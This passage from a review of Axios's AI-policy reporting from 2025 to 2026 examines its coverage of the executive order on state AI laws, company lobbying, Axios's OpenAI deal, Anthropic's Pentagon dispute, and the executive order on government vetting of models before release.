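The preview was more accurate on copyright. A source had predicted that the plan would not go far into copyright or model transparency, and the plan doesn't mention copyright. A senior official told ABC News that the use of copyrighted training data was a matter for the courts and that "Fair use is the law of the land", Good Morning America reported. Fair use is a legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. On transparency, the plan supports research into how models work but doesn't require companies to disclose anything about them.

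Six days before the plan came out, Axios also correctly predicted three executive orders, on AI infrastructure, technology exports and "woke" AI. Its sources had warned that the details weren't final, but Trump signed all three on the day of the plan's release.

In October, Gold and Curi reported in their free newsletter that layoffs during a government shutdown threatened AI work at the Commerce Department, which was responsible for many of the AI Action Plan's tasks. A budget office filing put the department's layoffs at about 600, while a Commerce official said 440 and could not explain the difference. A judge had temporarily blocked the firings.

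The Axios Pro headline, "Trump firings could derail AI action plan", was stronger than the evidence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology laid off fewer than 40 people, from a program for small manufacturers and another on business performance, neither of which was central to the plan. The cuts at the Bureau of Industry and Security were more relevant because the plan called for tighter enforcement of export controls, and the bureau was losing staff who answered companies' questions about compliance. But the prediction that the cuts would derail AI work came from an unnamed industry source.

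### The order against state laws

In November, Republicans in Congress looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defense bill. On November 19, Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* reported that the White House was also considering an executive order on the subject. The article relied on a copy of the draft order and a summary. A White House official called discussion of possible orders "speculation".

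Axios warned that the order would have "far less teeth than legislation", but it could direct agencies to sue states, withhold grants and press Congress to act.

The defense bill went ahead without preemption. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported on December 5 that the executive order was "back in play", according to three sources. The following week, Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) described two rival drafts that populist conservatives had sent to the White House. One would have made "human flourishing" the main aim of national AI policy and set up a working group with the states. The other would have targeted only "woke state AI laws". Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought it "extreme" to strike down every state AI law because of "a few bad apples".

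Trump signed the order on December 11. The text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) closely resembles the draft that Axios had described three weeks earlier:

| | Draft, as Axios reported it | Order as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" | "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" |
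| Lawsuits | Attorney general creates a task force within 30 days to challenge state laws | Same |
| Broadband grants | Commerce sets conditions for the remaining BEAD money within 90 days | Same deadline; states with "onerous" AI laws lose access only to non-deployment funds |
| FCC | Within 90 days, starts considering a disclosure standard that preempts state laws | Has 90 days from the publication of Commerce's list of onerous state laws |
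| Federal Trade Commission | Issues a policy statement on AI and deceptive practices within 90 days | Same deadline; must explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" |
| Proposal to Congress | A federal framework that preempts state laws | Same, but may not preempt lawful state rules on child safety, AI infrastructure such as data centers, or states' own use of AI |

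Non-deployment funds are the money left after a state has paid for its broadband networks, so the order threatened much less than the $42 billion Cantwell had worried about in June.

Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) called the populists' effort a "failed last-minute bid". Trump adopted neither of their drafts, but the exemptions limiting the proposal to Congress were new, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted, and they addressed some of the critics' complaints. Axios did not report these exemptions in its story on the signing. The exemptions restrict only what Trump's advisers may propose to Congress, so the Justice Department could still sue a state over a child safety law.

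### Preemption in late 2026

A week after the signing, Gold and Curi reported that legal experts expected the order to fare badly in court, and that the main fight would be in Congress. The Commerce Department missed the March deadline for its list of onerous state laws and its broadband conditions, and the Federal Trade Commission missed the same deadline for its statement. The late list also delayed the FCC, whose 90-day period could not begin until Commerce published it.

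In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, much closer to Blackburn's private proposal than to Cruz's ten years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the bill would also write existing federal AI programs into law. This responded to a 2025 objection that Congress was blocking the states while doing nothing itself. But one safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

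Congress had still not passed a general preemption law by the end of November 2026, and opponents were also fighting the administration's attempts to preempt state laws without one. The privacy group EPIC had contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). After the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

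## Late 2025 and 2026: company lobbying, Anthropic and government testing of AI models

While Congress argued over state AI laws, AI companies were expanding their presence in Washington. The first issue of AI+ Government, on September 12, 2025, had an exclusive about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told Gold that the company would double its Washington staff and open an office there in 2026, having outgrown a coworking space. Clark and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, were about to spend a week visiting members of Congress, including party leaders and committee heads.

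Clark is the only person the story quotes. Gold and Curi didn't report how many people Anthropic already had in Washington, so readers couldn't tell how many employees "double" would add. They repeated the company's revenue figure, $5 billion a year, and Clark's prediction that this was "small potatoes" compared with the year ahead. Nobody outside Anthropic commented on either, or on what the company wanted from Congress.

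Anthropic wanted Congress to make AI companies publish their safety and risk assessments, and it had endorsed S.B. 53, a California bill with a similar aim. Clark preferred a federal law but thought that "you've got to try some shots that are available to you". The news came ten weeks after the Senate voted down the state-law moratorium, and it showed other lobbyists that at least one large AI company would support a state law rather than wait for Congress.

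Axios had relied on lobbyists and company sources in this way since 2023, in its stories on the app store bill and Schumer's first forum. The October 24, 2025 issue of AI+ Government led with complaints about the Commerce Department's new program to promote AI exports. An unnamed industry source called the launch "extremely underwhelming". Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a firm that represents tech companies, said on the record that the administration was leaving too much for industry to work out. Lobbyists know a lot about such programs, but these lobbyists also had clients who might want money from this one. Commerce officials replied that companies had asked for a chance to comment before the program took applications.

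The same issue had firmer evidence about lobbying. Companies must disclose their federal lobbying costs every quarter, and Gold and Curi used the filings for July to September 2025. Meta spent the most. Nvidia spent $1.9 million, about three times its total for the previous quarter, and the chipmaker AMD went from $1.1 million to $1.5 million. Anthropic went from $920,000 to $1 million. The newsletter presented this as Anthropic breaking the $1 million mark, which made a rise of less than 9% sound dramatic. Anthropic's lobbying subjects in the filings included Trump's orders on data centers, AI exports and "woke AI". Clark had mentioned none of these to Gold in September.

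Critics of the industry also gave Axios exclusives. In January 2026, 11 advocacy groups gave Curi a letter complaining that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had deep ties to Big Tech. Gold and Curi quoted replies from two of the three leaders but didn't say what the ties were, so readers couldn't judge the accusation.

### Axios's deal with OpenAI

Axios has a financial tie to OpenAI, one of the companies it covers. In January 2025 the two signed a three-year agreement under which OpenAI would pay for new local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and ChatGPT would use Axios's journalism to answer questions, Axios (2025) reported. OpenAI called the deal a "content partnership". In *Axios, OpenAI go big in local*, Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei (2025), added that OpenAI would provide technical help. He had earlier criticized the "welfare-state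 mentality of companies begging OpenAI and Google for money", Nieman Lab (2025) noted.

By August 2026 the agreement covered 13 local newsletters. Columbia Journalism Review reported that neither company would reveal how much OpenAI was paying, and that OpenAI could train its models on Axios's free published coverage. That wording seems to exclude Axios Pro Tech Policy and include AI+ Government. There is no evidence that the agreement was connected to the closing of the paid newsletter.

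VandeHei told the magazine that the contract was "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. "There's an assumption that we're gonna write what we write," he said, and he thought readers could decide for themselves whether the coverage was biased. But readers can't do that if they don't know about the money, and Axios doesn't mention the deal in most of its stories about OpenAI. It generally discloses the deal only in stories about media deals, such as *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). The October 2025 newsletter with the lobbying figures also reported Senator Bernie Sanders's call to break up OpenAI and quoted the company's response at some length, but it didn't mention the deal.

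None of this shows that OpenAI's money changed what Axios published. The Sanders item was not favorable to OpenAI, and Axios has also covered allegations that ChatGPT played a role in teenagers' suicides. The missing disclosure is still a fault, which Axios could fix by adding one sentence to each story.

In a March 2026 memo to staff, VandeHei wrote that Axios was in talks with other AI companies about licensing, but he did not name them. He also assured staff that the company's AI work "falls exclusively outside of the journalism itself", according to Axios (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Columbia Journalism Review's account of an Axios reporter in Colorado who used ChatGPT to draft a public records request and then to identify which documents were missing from the reply.

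Axios also runs events on AI. The September 12 newsletter advertised a summit in Washington where the head of Scale AI, which sells data for training models, would speak alongside Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Ro Khanna. The notice listed no sponsors.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon made the designation under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

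On March 9, unnamed sources told Axios that the White House was preparing an executive order to remove Anthropic's AI from the whole government. *White House readies executive order to weed out Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) was confident in tone, but the White House doesn't appear to have issued the order. By May 1, Gold and Curi were describing it as something the White House "at one point considered".

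The courts then disagreed. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily barred the administration from enforcing its ban on Claude. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that as a result Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts and military contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but other agencies could still deal with the company.

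By then many of those agencies wanted to. Anthropic had developed a model, Mythos, that was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. The same ability made it valuable for defending government networks.

On April 28, Axios reported in *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Mythos. One source described this as a way to "save face and bring em back in". Axios also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had met Amodei. The White House was also inviting companies to "table reads" of possible guidance that could undo the budget office's instruction not to use Anthropic. Reuters repeated the story that day in *White House drafts guidance to bypass Anthropic's risk flag* (2026),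 but said it could not immediately verify it. Without denying the report outright, the White House called anything not announced by the president "pure speculation".

This was a good scoop, which Axios credited to Curi and Gold the following week. The reporters were careful to warn that the guidance might help civilian agencies without ending the Pentagon's dispute, and that the underlying disagreement over surveillance and weapons would remain even if the Pentagon dropped the designation. They also explained that the Pentagon was still using Claude, on older terms and without the latest updates.

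Three days later, Gold and Curi reported that talks were "in flux" and that no draft was final. The Pentagon had meanwhile signed agreements with seven other AI companies, and Hegseth had told Congress that Anthropic was "run by an ideological lunatic". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told the newsletter that when one agency's contract talks set policy for the whole government, other agencies look for exceptions because they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

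The AI order that Trump eventually signed in June doesn't mention Anthropic or the designation. It directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help other agencies get access to the most capable models "where appropriate". That could include Mythos, but it is much less than the reversal the sources had described.

Anthropic did no better at the D.C. Circuit. At the May 19 hearing, the government argued that the military could not rely on a company that might cut off its service for "ideological" reasons. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) noted that the administration was trying to adopt Mythos at the same time. In August, the California court blocked the designation it was reviewing, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the court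 had found that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

On September 25, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.) Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from employees of OpenAI and Google, while only one supported the government.

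Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20. In April, Axios had reported that some people at both the Pentagon and Anthropic expected the Pentagon to lift the designation "at some point", but the Pentagon had not done so seven months later.

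### The draft order on new models

Mythos also changed the White House's position on regulation. In early May 2026, fifteen months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, the New York Times reported that he was considering an order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* summarized that report and added that Gold and Sam Sabin, Axios's cybersecurity reporter, had learned of a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The Commerce Department had just announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

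On May 20, Axios published a scoop on the order itself, *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*. It relied on one source's summary of the order, which a second source confirmed. Under a "voluntary framework", AI companies would share their most capable models with the government "at least 90 days before public release" and would also give some operators of critical infrastructure access. Axios expected the order that week.

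Politico published the full draft two days later, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed a copy from its own source. As Axios had reported, the draft was voluntary and had sections on cybersecurity and "covered frontier models", but Axios's sentence about 90 days was wrong in two ways.

Axios reported that the government would get access at least 90 days before a model's public release, but the draft said "up to 90 days". For an AI company deciding whether to join, this was the more serious of Axios's two mistakes, because it implied a wait of three months or more before releasing a model, when the period could be much shorter. The draft also counted back from the day a company planned to give the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, rather than from its public release. Partners would get a model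 before the public did, so the government could still have seen some models more than 90 days before their public release.

Politico's own report from before the leak, E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*, got the maximum right but also counted it from public release. It reported that the White House had begun describing the order to industry officials on Tuesday night, May 19. If both outlets' sources heard the same briefing, that would explain the shared mistake. It would also make Axios's second source a weak check, because two people who heard the same loose summary would confirm each other's errors.

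Axios didn't know which agencies would run the framework. The draft assigned its design to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. The NSA's director would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. This gap in the scoop was important because an intelligence agency would be setting the threshold in secret. Axios also hadn't reported the clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", although it had given readers the general idea by calling the framework "voluntary".

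### What followed

Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before it was due. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Politico reported, according to Gizmodo, that David Sacks had warned him the night before that a voluntary review could slow companies down and later become mandatory. According to other reports, Trump called it off because the best-known chief executives could not come.

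He signed the order on June 2, without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change cut the government's maximum period of access from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also noted that the commerce secretary now had a role. That was a small change, since the draft had already included the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) shows that the final order kept the draft's clause against mandatory licensing word for word.

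It did not protect companies for long. On June 12, the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market, and by the end of the month OpenAI was waiting for approval to release GPT-5.6. Lee (2026) concluded in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that this was becoming policy for the whole industry. The order gave the government no power to withdraw models or hold up their release, so anyone who had read only the leaked draft or only the Axios scoop would have expected a much less restrictive system.

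The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported an official's statement that it was final on August 3, two days after the deadline. The White House didn't publish it, so reporters again had to piece together what it contained. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it would exempt lower-cost "open" models. Later that month, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but would not say which companies were taking part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". That judgment fits what happened in June,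 but the rules are hard to assess because nobody outside the process can read them.

On October 6, the two former co-authors published separate stories on the subject. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor exclusive, covered a letter from two Democratic senators who wanted to know how much the industry had influenced the framework. Curi, writing for Axios, cited sources who said the Commerce Department was managing the reviews and had already used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This answered part of the question that the NSA official had avoided in August.

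Curi also interviewed Scott Kupor, co-chair of Trump's new AI task force, who argued that detailed legislation would soon be out of date. He and other officials preferred outside audits and direct reports to company boards, reasoning that securities law would then punish companies that hid problems. A week later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether companies in it could share their models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December. The task force had 120 days, so its recommendations were not due until early 2027.
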